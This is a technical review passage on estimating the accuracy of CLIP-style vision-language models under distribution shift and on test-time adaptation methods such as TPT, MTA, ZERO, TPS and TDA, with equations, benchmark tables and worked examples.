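Zero-shot calibration is often reasonable on ordinary tasks. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.43 points and an average accuracy of 74.30% over ten fine-grained datasets, using only part of each dataset's class list. The ECE ranged from 1.60 on Caltech101 to 9.12 on EuroSAT's satellite images, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. These datasets also don't isolate the effect of a shift.

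Calibration can fail badly when something in the image suggests a wrong answer. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked open text-generating models yes/no questions about whether an object was present. They pasted onto each image a sentence denying that a visible object was there. The models misled by this text still had a mean confidence of 86%, compared with 94% on clean images. Average confidence would therefore reflect only a small part of the accuracy loss.

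Changing the model also changes its calibration. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning can make confidence match accuracy less closely, especially on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that test-time adaptation can raise confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. Any estimator based on confidence therefore needs new reference measurements after fine-tuning or adaptation.

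### A threshold set on reference data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't require confidence to equal accuracy. It gives each image a score *s*(*x*), either the confidence or the negative of the entropy, and works in three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference images.
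2. Find the threshold *t* for which the share of reference images scoring at least *t* equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate accuracy on the new images as the share that score at least *t*.

With 𝟙 equal to 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the last two steps are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{ref}} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) \geq t] = \text{acc}_{\text{ref}} \qquad \widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{new}} \mathbb{1}[s(x_j) \geq t]$$

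Suppose a model gets 670 of 1,000 reference images right, and 670 of the 1,000 have a confidence of at least 0.62. If 540 of 1,000 new images reach 0.62, the estimated accuracy on the new images is 54%.

The estimate is correct whenever the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right ones below it. It fails when the shift makes these numbers unequal, for instance by adding confident mistakes. If every image belonged to a class missing from the list, accuracy would be zero, but some images would probably still score above the threshold.

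Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other estimators on classifiers trained for each task. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, after temperature scaling and with negative entropy as ATC's score. "Two-model agreement" estimates accuracy as the share of new images on which two separately trained copies of a model give the same answer.

| Shift | Average confidence | Two-model agreement | ATC |
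|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| fMoW, satellite images | 12.84 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

Temperature scaling was essential for estimating accuracy from average confidence, which had an error of 24.62 points on ImageNet corruptions without it. But it raised ATC's error on the same corruptions from 2.61 to 4.89 points.

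The last two rows test models on new subpopulations of familiar classes, such as dog breeds absent from training, and all three estimators did badly on them. Accuracy estimated from a random sample of *n* labelled images has an average absolute error of at most about 40/√*n* points. ATC's error of 0.80 points on natural shifts is therefore as good as labelling about 2,500 images, but its error of 11.39 points on Living-17 is only as good as labelling about a dozen.

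These classifiers were not zero-shot CLIP models, so the errors don't transfer directly to CLIP. The calculation is the same for CLIP, and a few hundred labelled deployment images would show how far off the estimate is.

### Agreement between models

Estimating accuracy from the agreement between two models assumes that models tend to disagree on hard images. But if both give an image the same wrong label, the estimate counts it as correct. For example, two models that label every foggy animal a polar bear agree perfectly on those images. The estimate for a model is correct only if these shared mistakes are as common as images that only that model labels correctly.

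Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to correct for this with more models. Where models' accuracy on the reference and shifted sets follows a line, as it does for ImageNet-V2, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. Since agreement needs no labels, it can supply the line for accuracy:

1. Run at least three models on the reference images and the new ones.
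2. For every pair of models, compute how often they agree on each set.
3. Fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* through these pairs of agreement rates.
4. Apply the same line to each model's reference accuracy.

The fit uses the probit scale Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}) + b$$

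With a hypothetical slope of 0.9 and intercept of −0.3, a model with 67% reference accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of 54% on the new images.

A fuller version of the method, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new images. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.06 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.14 for ATC. On CIFAR-10.1, another set of newly collected images, they were off by an average of 1.11 points, compared with 1.21 for ATC.

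The method isn't justified when accuracy doesn't follow a line, or when agreement follows a different one. The first problem is usually visible without labels, because agreement then doesn't follow a line closely either. On the tissue images of Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, a line explained only 23% and 42% of the variation in agreement, respectively. ALine-D's estimates were off by about 5 points on these datasets and ATC's by about 12, although plain average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam.

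A mismatch between the two lines is harder to notice. Zero-shot CLIP lies above the accuracy line of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so a line fitted to those classifiers could underestimate CLIP's accuracy. Comparison models with similar pretraining are safer. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models. On ImageNet-C, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 15.0% of the true accuracy and ATC's by 15.9%, which is about 4 points when the true accuracy is 25%. These results exclude the corruptions on which agreement correlated poorly.

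### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, because the same images can be compatible with different accuracies. This holds even with complete knowledge of the reference data and unlimited unlabelled images.

For example, suppose a camera photographs only herons and deer, in equal numbers, and its pictures come in just two types, heron-like and deer-like. Of the herons, 90% look heron-like, as do 30% of the deer. A model that goes by appearance is right 80% of the time. Later, 84% of the pictures look heron-like, which has at least two possible explanations:

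- Herons now make up 90% of the animals, and each species looks as it did before. Accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
- Heron-like pictures have become more common, but a picture of either type is as likely to show a heron as before. Accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

Any estimator gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Telling the two cases apart requires labels or outside knowledge, such as a count of the herons on the river.

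### From batches to single images

Huang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a batch of images had a correlation of −0.929 with the entropy of its predictions and 0.916 with their confidence. A rise in average entropy is therefore a good warning that accuracy has fallen.

Converting entropy into an accuracy figure is less reliable. A correlation of −0.929 leaves prediction errors about 37% as large as the spread in batch accuracy, so if that spread were 15 points (an invented figure), the errors would typically be about 5.5 points. The relationship also varies between shifts. In Adachi and colleagues' measurements, a straight line through the ImageNet and ImageNet-C results predicts 54% accuracy for ImageNet-A from its entropy, but the actual accuracy was 33%. (ImageNet-A's shorter class list complicates the comparison.)

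Even a perfect correlation between entropy and accuracy across batches wouldn't show which predictions are wrong. Suppose every image in a clean batch has an entropy of 0.5 and 70% of the predictions are right, while every image in a noisy batch has an entropy of 2.5 and 25% are right. Entropy separates the two batches, but within each batch it is the same for right and wrong predictions. In practice, entropy does carry some information about single images, but the correlation across batches doesn't measure how much.

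Even well-calibrated confidence doesn't establish whether an individual prediction is right. Of 64 predictions that each have a well-calibrated confidence of 60%, about 38 will be right, usually between 31 and 46, but the confidence doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

Some methods try to detect individual errors. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) models how each class's embeddings vary across ImageNet's training images, then tests error detection on ImageNet-V2, -C and -A. Such detectors can also fail under shift. According to *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026), a detector called ViLU gets worse on ImageNet-R even though CLIP still recognises the images, because ViLU treats an unfamiliar style as unfamiliar content. That paper proposes a competing method,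 so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing between models without labels

A label-free accuracy estimate can be good enough for choosing among several models even if its absolute value is wrong. Mohammad and Younis tested nine such estimators on this task. On questions about objects missing from COCO photographs, which few models got wrong, choosing the model with the highest average confidence gave an error rate only 0.6 points above the best model's. On similar questions about OpenImages photographs, the gap was 12.0 points, and it could exceed 40 points with text that denied the presence of a visible object.

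Their alternative, Shift-Reliance Alignment, predicts a model's errors from its weaknesses. For a single misleading cue, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{error on reference questions} + R \cdot d$$

Here *R* is the extra error when the cue misleads, and *d* is the share of deployment questions on which it does. The researchers measure *R* by editing reference images. For example, they might erase a remote control from an image of a living room, then compare the model's error rate on whether the remote is present with its error rate on whether an unrelated absent object is present. A separate detector estimates *d*.

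Suppose model A has a reference error of 5% and *R* = 40 points, while model B has a reference error of 10% and *R* = 10 points. If the cue misleads on half the questions, A's error is 25% and B's is 15%, so B is the better choice despite its higher reference error.

The researchers fixed their predictions before testing on new OpenImages and Objects365 photographs, where most questions were misleading. Choosing a model by its score gave an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by reference error. On COCO, the scores gave no clear gain and were several times higher than the true error rates, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating accuracy.

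The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled images or questions from the same collection to calibrate the detector. Choosing the model with the fewest errors on 650 labelled questions came within 0.4 points of the method on OpenImages and Objects365, and on COCO it beat the method with 100 labelled questions. The method is therefore most useful when one calibration set can be reused across many deployments.

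### Monitoring after the first sample

For one model in one deployment, a practical approach is to label about 400 random images and use them to set the ATC threshold. The share of later images above the threshold is then a running estimate of accuracy, which still carries the first sample's uncertainty of about ±5 points. A change of more than a few points in that share is a reason to label a new sample. Labelling a new sample at regular intervals also helps, because a shift that causes confident mistakes may leave the share unchanged.

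## Adapting to one image at a time

Episodic methods adapt to each test image separately, usually by using altered views of it. They need no earlier images and no information about how often each class appears, so they suit a service that receives unrelated images from many users. But the views all come from one image and the same model classifies them, so if the model misclassifies the image, it may also misclassify most of the views.

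### Test-time prompt tuning

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced TPT, which Dong and colleagues describe as the first test-time adaptation method for pretrained vision-language models. TPT adjusts only the prompt and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. The text encoder first converts each word of a prompt into a vector. TPT starts from the four vectors for "a photo of a" and adjusts their 2,048 numbers directly, so the resulting vectors may not correspond to any real words.

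For each test image, TPT goes through these steps:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. Compute the class probabilities for every view, using the starting prompt.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is 6 of the 64.
4. Average the class probabilities of the kept views.
5. Change the prompt by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average.
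6. Classify the original image with the new prompt.
7. Reset the prompt before the next image.

If **v** is the prompt, *S* the set of kept views and *xᵢ* the *i*-th view, the loss in step 5 is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c \qquad \bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p_{\mathbf{v}}(c \mid x_i)$$

Step 3 is there because a random crop can cut out the object, and the model is often unsure what such a crop shows. The loss reaches zero only if the model assigns all its probability to the same class for every kept view, so Shu and colleagues present step 5 as a way to make its predictions consistent across views. They chose to adjust the prompt because earlier work had found that fine-tuning a pretrained model can damage its features and robustness. Without the reset in step 7, changes to the prompt build up from image to image and accuracy collapses.

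TPT classifies the original image in step 6, so the views affect its answer only through the prompt. If the gradient step had size zero, TPT would give the same answers as plain CLIP.

Shu and colleagues reported that TPT raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.6 points on average under natural shifts and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues measured smaller gains of 2.7 and 4.3 points in their TTABC benchmark. The optimizer may account for some of the difference, because they used plain gradient descent and the original method uses AdamW. The choice of views may also contribute, since TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 52.0% to 53.8% when they replaced the AugMix distortions with plain crops and flips.

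Later methods also lower entropy but adjust different things. Dong and colleagues list variants that tune vectors added to the image input, a small set of attention weights, or noise.

### MTA, ZERO and TPS

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, asked whether tuning the prompt was necessary. Their method, MTA, tries to improve the image embedding instead. It uses the mode of the 64 view embeddings, the point around which they are most densely packed, because a plain average would give a crop of empty grass the same weight as a crop of the animal.

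It gives each view *i* a weight *yᵢ*, called its inlierness score, and alternates between updating the mode **m** and the weights:

$$\mathbf{m} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i y_i K_i \mathbf{f}_i}{\sum_i y_i K_i} \qquad y_i \leftarrow \frac{\exp\big((K_i + \lambda \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j)/\lambda_y\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((K_k + \lambda \sum_j w_{kj}\, y_j)/\lambda_y\big)}$$

Here **f**ᵢ is the view's embedding, and *Kᵢ* is proportional to exp(−‖**f**ᵢ − **m**‖²/*h*²), so it is large for views close to the mode. The bandwidth *h* controls how quickly *Kᵢ* falls with distance. Both λ and λ_y are fixed constants. The affinity *wᵢⱼ* is the product of two views' probabilities for each class, summed over all classes. For example, views with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) have an affinity of 0.73, but the first view has an affinity of 0.135 with (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). A view therefore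 gains weight if it lies near the mode or makes the same prediction as other heavily weighted views.

When the updates converge, MTA predicts the class whose text embedding is closest to **m**. It computes no gradients, so it can work through an online service that returns only embeddings. It has no entropy cutoff, but confidence still affects the result indirectly, because two views that spread their probability evenly over 200 classes have an affinity of only 0.005.

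ZERO, also from 2024, keeps TPT's views and entropy filter but drops the prompt update. It sets the temperature to zero before combining the kept views, which puts all of a view's probability on its most likely class. A prediction of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), for example, becomes (1, 0, 0), so averaging the views amounts to a majority vote. One reason to use a vote is that altering an image can make CLIP overconfident, and a vote doesn't depend on CLIP's confidence in each view. Huang and colleagues kept the most confident 30% of views for ZERO, or 19 of the 64.

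TPS keeps the gradient step but applies it directly to the class text embeddings. It adds a shift vector **s**_c, initially zero, to the embedding **t**_c of each class:

$$\mathbf{t}'_c = \mathbf{t}_c + \mathbf{s}_c$$

One step then adjusts all the shifts. Each class can move separately, whereas in TPT all classes share four prompt vectors. TPS also saves time and memory by not computing gradients through the text encoder.

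The table gives TTABC's results for CLIP ViT-B/16, in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.72 | 60.86 | 47.87 | 73.98 | 46.08 | 57.20 |
| TPT | 68.85 | 63.06 | 52.12 | 76.52 | 47.94 | 59.91 |
| MTA | 69.02 | 63.17 | 54.65 | 76.88 | 48.36 | 60.77 |
| ZERO | 68.94 | 63.26 | 56.08 | 76.67 | 47.72 | 60.93 |
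| TPS | 70.29 | 64.01 | 58.44 | 79.30 | 50.28 | 63.01 |

All four methods gain most on ImageNet-A. Cropping can enlarge a small animal or remove a distracting background, but it doesn't make a sketch look more like a photograph. That would explain the smaller gains on ImageNet-Sketch, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

TPS has the highest accuracy on every set, but it starts from better text, since its class embeddings include descriptions written with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues' tests with different step sizes give a rough idea of how much these descriptions contribute. With steps one-fiftieth of the usual size, TPS still scored 52.0% on ImageNet-A, about 4 points above plain CLIP. Steps that small probably change little, so most of those 4 points likely come from the descriptions. The full-sized step adds another 6.5 points. ZERO and MTA don't get the same descriptions in the benchmark,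 so the results aren't enough to conclude that shifting class embeddings works better than voting.

Outside the ImageNet family, the gains are small. Averaged over the ten fine-grained datasets, they range from 0.4 points for ZERO to 1.4 for TPS. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ZERO lowers accuracy from 42.0% to 37.2%, and Zanella and Ben Ayed report that MTA lowers it by about 3 points. Cropping may remove context needed to recognise land use.

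### More views, stricter selection and more steps

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of TPT and TPS separately. Even with a single gradient step, using more views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, and accuracy rose almost steadily as they added views.

The confidence filter mattered about as much. On ImageNet-A, TPT scored 49.1% with all 64 views, 50.2% with the most confident half and 52.0% with the most confident tenth. TPS scored 50.8%, 54.5% and 58.5% with the same settings. Ranking views by the probability of their most likely class instead of by entropy gave slightly lower accuracy with the top tenth, 51.7% for TPT and 56.9% for TPS.

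More elaborate views don't necessarily help. DiffTPT, a variant of TPT, uses a diffusion model to generate new pictures from the test image. In TTABC, it scored 50.9% on ImageNet-A, lower than TPT with ordinary distortions.

More gradient steps also raised TPT's accuracy, but slowly. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A in percent and TPT's running time for the whole set.

| Gradient steps per image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
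|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT accuracy | 52.03 | 53.69 | 54.91 | 55.96 | 56.11 |
| TPS accuracy | 58.47 | 58.87 | 59.16 | 59.17 | 59.21 |
| TPT time (seconds) | 1,546 | 2,733 | 6,285 | 12,142 | 23,943 |

Twenty steps lifted TPT by 4.1 points at about 15 times the cost. TPS gained less than a point after its first step.

Taking one larger step is a risky shortcut. Doubling the usual step size raised TPT's accuracy to 52.7%, but multiplying it by ten reduced accuracy to 47.4%, slightly below plain CLIP. Finding the best size for a new deployment would require labelled images.

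### Which step produces the gain

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, audited the common recipe by changing one stage at a time. They computed each view's embedding once and reused it in every comparison, so random differences between crops couldn't affect the result. On ImageNet-A, the stages had these effects on accuracy:

| Stage | Effect (points) |
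|---|---|
| Selecting views by entropy | +18.94 |
| Averaging the selected views | +2.13 |
| Taking a gradient step | −0.03 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero in a paired test. By this measure, nearly all of the benefit comes from selecting views.

The 18.94-point gain is measured against random crops without selection, not against plain CLIP. Sukumar and Thayasiyam illustrate the effect of selection as a rise from 40% to 59%, while plain CLIP scores 47.87% on the original images. If those round figures are the real start and end points, random crops without selection score about 8 points lower than plain CLIP, and selection improves on plain CLIP by about 11 points.

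Despite an apparent conflict, the audit's result is compatible with TTABC's finding that 20 gradient steps raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, because the two measure different predictions. Sukumar and Thayasiyam treat the average of the kept views as the method's answer. This fits ZERO, which combines the kept views directly, but TPT classifies the original image with the tuned prompt, as Zanella and Ben Ayed point out.

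For example, suppose the model assigns the original photograph 55% "wolf" and 45% "dog", while its predictions for the kept crops average 20% "wolf" and 80% "dog". The average already favours "dog", and a gradient step that makes it more confident doesn't change that. TPT still answers "wolf" until the prompt has changed enough for the model to predict "dog" for the original photograph too. One step might make the two classes equally likely, and a few more could put "dog" ahead.

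So TPT's gradient steps gradually move the prediction for the original image toward the one the kept views gave from the start. Two of Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a very small step, TPT scored 48.1%, almost the same as plain CLIP. With 20 steps, it scored 56.11%, almost the same as ZERO's 56.08% without any gradient steps. The match with ZERO is partly a coincidence, because the two methods kept different numbers of views and combined them differently. A direct test would record the predictions for the original image and the kept views after every gradient step, which neither paper does.

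Sukumar and Thayasiyam conclude that users can delete the gradient step and save most of the computation. This advice is sound only if users also take the answer from the kept views, because deleting the step from TPT and changing nothing else gives plain CLIP.

### Why the step leaves the average's answer alone

Take an image with three possible classes, of which the second is correct, and four views:

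| View | Class 1 | Class 2 (true) | Class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

Keeping the two views with the lowest entropy leaves A and C. Their average is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), so the prediction is class 1, which is wrong even though C was right. Averaging all four views also gives class 1, with (0.435, 0.395, 0.17), as does a vote among all four, by three to one. A vote between A and C is a tie.

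To see what a gradient step would do, let *z_ic* be view *i*'s score for class *c* before the softmax. Lowering the entropy of the average pushes this score by

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{ic}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c'} p_{ic}\, p_{ic'} \log \frac{\bar{p}_c}{\bar{p}_{c'}}$$

Each term compares class *c* with another class *c′* and favours the one with the higher average probability, however small the difference. The factor *p_ic p_ic′* makes a term tiny unless the model assigns both classes some probability for that view. A view with a completely certain prediction therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. The entropy filter keeps the views with the most certain predictions, which have the least influence on the step.

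In the example, suppose the step could change every score directly by the amount in this formula. The average would go from (0.500, 0.450, 0.050) to (0.502, 0.452, 0.046). Its entropy would fall from 0.86 to 0.85, mostly because class 3 loses probability, and class 1 would still have the highest probability.

The views don't move towards agreement either. A's probability for class 1 rises from 0.90 to 0.907, and C's probability for class 2 rises from 0.85 to 0.857. Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive the general condition under which lowering the entropy makes a dissenting view's prediction more confident. This weakens the idea that TPT works by making its views consistent.

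In practice, a change to the prompt affects many scores at once. The measured score changes matched the direction given by the formula only 61.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The formula therefore helps explain why the step has no effect on accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the step never changes an answer. The researchers also tested MEMO, an older method that adjusts the network's parameters and uses no view filter. Its gradient step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of the 54 settings.

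### Whether entropy finds the right views

A better choice among the same views would have corrected the mistake in the example. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view gives the right prediction. Between 49% and 73% of the errors in their tests were reducible. An oracle that uses the true label to choose the same number of views would have raised accuracy by 12 to 27 points, depending on the dataset and encoder.

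To test whether entropy could be used to tell correct views from incorrect ones in these cases, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct view of an image has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means that every correct view has lower entropy than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Looking only at images where the average was wrong could bias this test, because confident views strongly influence the average. The researchers therefore split each image's 64 views into two random halves, using one to decide whether the image counted as a recoverable error and the other to test the ranking.

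With CLIP ViT-B/16, entropy scored 0.788 over all images but 0.503 on recoverable errors. The ResNet-50 version gave similar scores of 0.738 and 0.501. Low entropy is a good sign that a view is right when the method would probably have succeeded anyway, but it is almost no help in choosing which view to trust when the average is wrong.

They also measured accuracy on the recoverable errors, again deciding on one half of the views which images to include and choosing views from the other half:

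| How the views are chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 17.17 |
| By lowest entropy | 20.15 |
| By an oracle with the true label | 84.03 |

Selecting views by entropy beats random choice by 2.98 points (95% interval 1.28 to 4.72), but it recovers only about 4.5% of the difference between random choice and the oracle. The gain is compatible with a ranking score near 0.5 because the ranking test compares all pairs of views, while selection uses only the most confident few.

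The oracle's 84% is an upper bound that we shouldn't expect any real method to approach. With dozens of views, the prediction for at least one may be correct by luck. If each prediction were a coin toss between two classes, an oracle could almost always find a correct one, even though the predictions would contain no information about the answer.

### Why a confident view can be wrong

Entropy does not depend on which class a prediction favours. The predictions (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) have the same entropy, although one may be right and the other wrong.

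Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how much accuracy is lost by ignoring which class each probability belongs to, as entropy does. They trained two otherwise identical models to predict the probability a view gives the true class. One received the view's class probabilities in class order, and the other received them sorted by size, which hides the classes they belong to. Selecting views with the first model gave accuracy 8.6 points higher on average, and higher in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder. Both models needed labels for training, so the experiment measures the value of class identity but doesn't provide a method for using it at test time.

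*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more concrete source of confident mistakes. In its example of a green sleeping bag on grass, many crops show a long green shape outdoors, which also fits "tank", so the model may confidently predict the wrong class for many of them.

Voting works best when the views make independent mistakes. If 19 independent views each choose the right one of two classes 60% of the time, their majority is right about 81% of the time. If all 19 contain the same misleading green shape, the vote may be no better than a single view. Lowering the entropy can then make matters worse by increasing the model's confidence in "tank".

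Yun and colleagues propose using a first vote only to list likely classes. Their method then finds the parts of the image that support more than one of these classes and tunes the prompt so that those parts favour none of them. A second vote among the listed classes, with the tuned prompt, gives the final prediction. In the example, the green shape would count equally for "tank" and "sleeping bag", so other details would decide between them. The method depends on separating shared features from distinctive ones, but it can do this only approximately, by covering parts of the image and measuring how the predictions change.

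Scores based on embeddings may not avoid the problem. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested scores that measure how central each view's embedding is among the others and how similar it is to the original image's. On recoverable errors, these scores ranked views slightly worse than chance, at 0.454 for ViT-B/16 and 0.468 for ResNet-50. This raises doubts about MTA, which favours views in dense regions. However, the researchers did not run MTA, and its score also depends on how similar the views' predictions are.

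### Ranking views by crop area

The software that makes a random crop knows how much of the image the crop covers. In the audit's setup, this ranges from 8% to 100%. A crop covering 8% may show only background and still get a confident prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore combined the entropy ranking with a ranking by crop area:

$$\text{score}_i = (1 - \omega)\, r_i^{\text{entropy}} + \omega\, r_i^{\text{area}}$$

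The entropy rank is higher for views with lower entropy, and the area rank is higher for views with larger crops. The weight ω sets how much the area rank counts, and ω = 0 gives the usual entropy rule.

Suppose that views A, B, C and D in the earlier example cover 10%, 60%, 90% and 30% of the image. With ω = 0.6, their scores are 2.2, 2.6, 3.6 and 1.6, so the rule keeps B and C. Their average is (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), which correctly predicts class 2. (These areas are invented to make the rule succeed. If C had been the smallest crop, the rule would have dropped it.)

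The researchers tested every selection rule on the same views of 2,000 images from each of 15 datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16. Tsallis entropy is a variant of Shannon entropy that weights small probabilities differently.

| Test set | Entropy | Tsallis entropy | Entropy and crop area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
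| Pets | 86.0 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| EuroSAT | 39.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 45.9 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.2 |

Adding crop area improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 datasets, though the gain was statistically significant on only 7. On ImageNet-A, the gain was just 0.3 points, or about six images out of 2,000, and replacing ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy helped more. With Tsallis entropy in place, crop area brought little further benefit.

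Some of the average gain may not come from crop area. The researchers chose ω and the number of views to keep separately for each dataset, using labelled images other than those they were scoring, but they left the entropy rule at its standard 10%. A fairer comparison would have tuned the number of views for the entropy rule in the same way.

Anyone using the rule on new images would need labels too, or have to trust settings from another dataset. Sukumar and Thayasiyam suggest checking in advance how well crop area separates correct views from incorrect ones. Across the datasets, that separation had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the size of the gain. The check requires knowing which views are correct, although they call it label-free.

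It is also unclear why crop area helps. The researchers wrote down two explanations before testing them, and both failed. According to one, the rule should work when an object fills the frame but not for textures. EuroSAT, which they had expected to benefit least, gained the most, and the texture dataset DTD gained 1.4 points with ResNet-50 but lost 0.8 with ViT-B/16. A dataset's gain with one encoder poorly predicted its gain with the other, so the rule needs retesting whenever the model changes.

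## Using earlier test images without changing the weights

A method that adapts to one image at a time can use only that image and the class names. If CLIP confuses satellite pictures of rivers with pictures of highways, more crops of the same picture may not help. But a service that has already processed a thousand satellite pictures can compare a new one with them. CLIP will have recognised some of the rivers confidently, and the new picture may look much more like those than like any confidently recognised highway, even if its embedding is slightly closer to the text "highway" than to "river".

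Several online methods use earlier test images to correct CLIP's scores without changing its encoders. They store the images' embeddings, or summaries of them, outside the model. This can only work if images of the same class have similar embeddings. CLIP must also label enough of the images correctly to begin with, because the store contains pseudo-labels instead of true ones.

### How TDA works

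*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the training-free dynamic adapter (TDA). TDA builds on Tip-Adapter, which compares each new image with a few labelled images from each class. TDA has no labelled images, so it collects test images and their pseudo-labels instead.

TDA has two stores, called caches. The positive cache holds up to three confident images per class, and the negative cache holds up to two uncertain ones. For each test image, TDA goes through these steps:

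1. Compute the image embedding and CLIP's zero-shot probabilities.
2. Take the most probable class as the pseudo-label.
3. If the positive cache has a free place for that class, store the embedding there.
4. If the class is full, find its stored image with the highest entropy. Replace that image if the new one has lower entropy, and otherwise leave the cache as it is.
5. If the new image's entropy is between 0.2 and 0.5, apply the same two rules to the negative cache.
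6. Compare the new embedding with all the stored ones and adjust CLIP's scores.
7. Predict the class with the highest adjusted score.

If **f** is the new image's embedding and **t**_c the text embedding of class *c*, the adjusted score is

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{t}_c)}{\tau} + \alpha \sum_{i \in P_c} e^{-\beta(1 - \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{q}_i))} - \alpha' \sum_{j \in N} m_{jc}\, e^{-\beta'(1 - \cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{q}_j))}$$

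The first term is CLIP's usual score. (Karmanov and colleagues write it without the temperature τ, but the cache terms would then far outweigh it.) In the second term, *P_c* is the set of images stored in the positive cache for class *c*, with embeddings **q**ᵢ. Each image raises the score of class *c* by at most α, and β controls how quickly this contribution shrinks as similarity to the new image falls. In the third term, *N* is the set of images in the negative cache, and *m_jc* is 1 if stored image *j* counts against class *c* and 0 otherwise.

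### A two-class example

Suppose the classes are "river" and "highway", and a new satellite picture shows a river. The picture's cosine similarity is 0.235 to the text for "river" and 0.240 to that for "highway". With τ = 0.01, the scores are 23.5 and 24.0, so CLIP predicts "highway" with a probability of 62%.

The positive cache is full, with three images for each class. The table uses invented cosines, with α = 2 and β = 5 as in Huang and colleagues' TTABC benchmark.

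| Stored image | Pseudo-label | Cosine with the new image | Added to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| 2 | river | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3 | river | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 4 | highway | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5 | highway | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 6 | highway | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The cache adds 2.89 to "river" and 1.07 to "highway", for totals of 26.39 and 25.07. TDA therefore predicts "river", with a probability of 79%.

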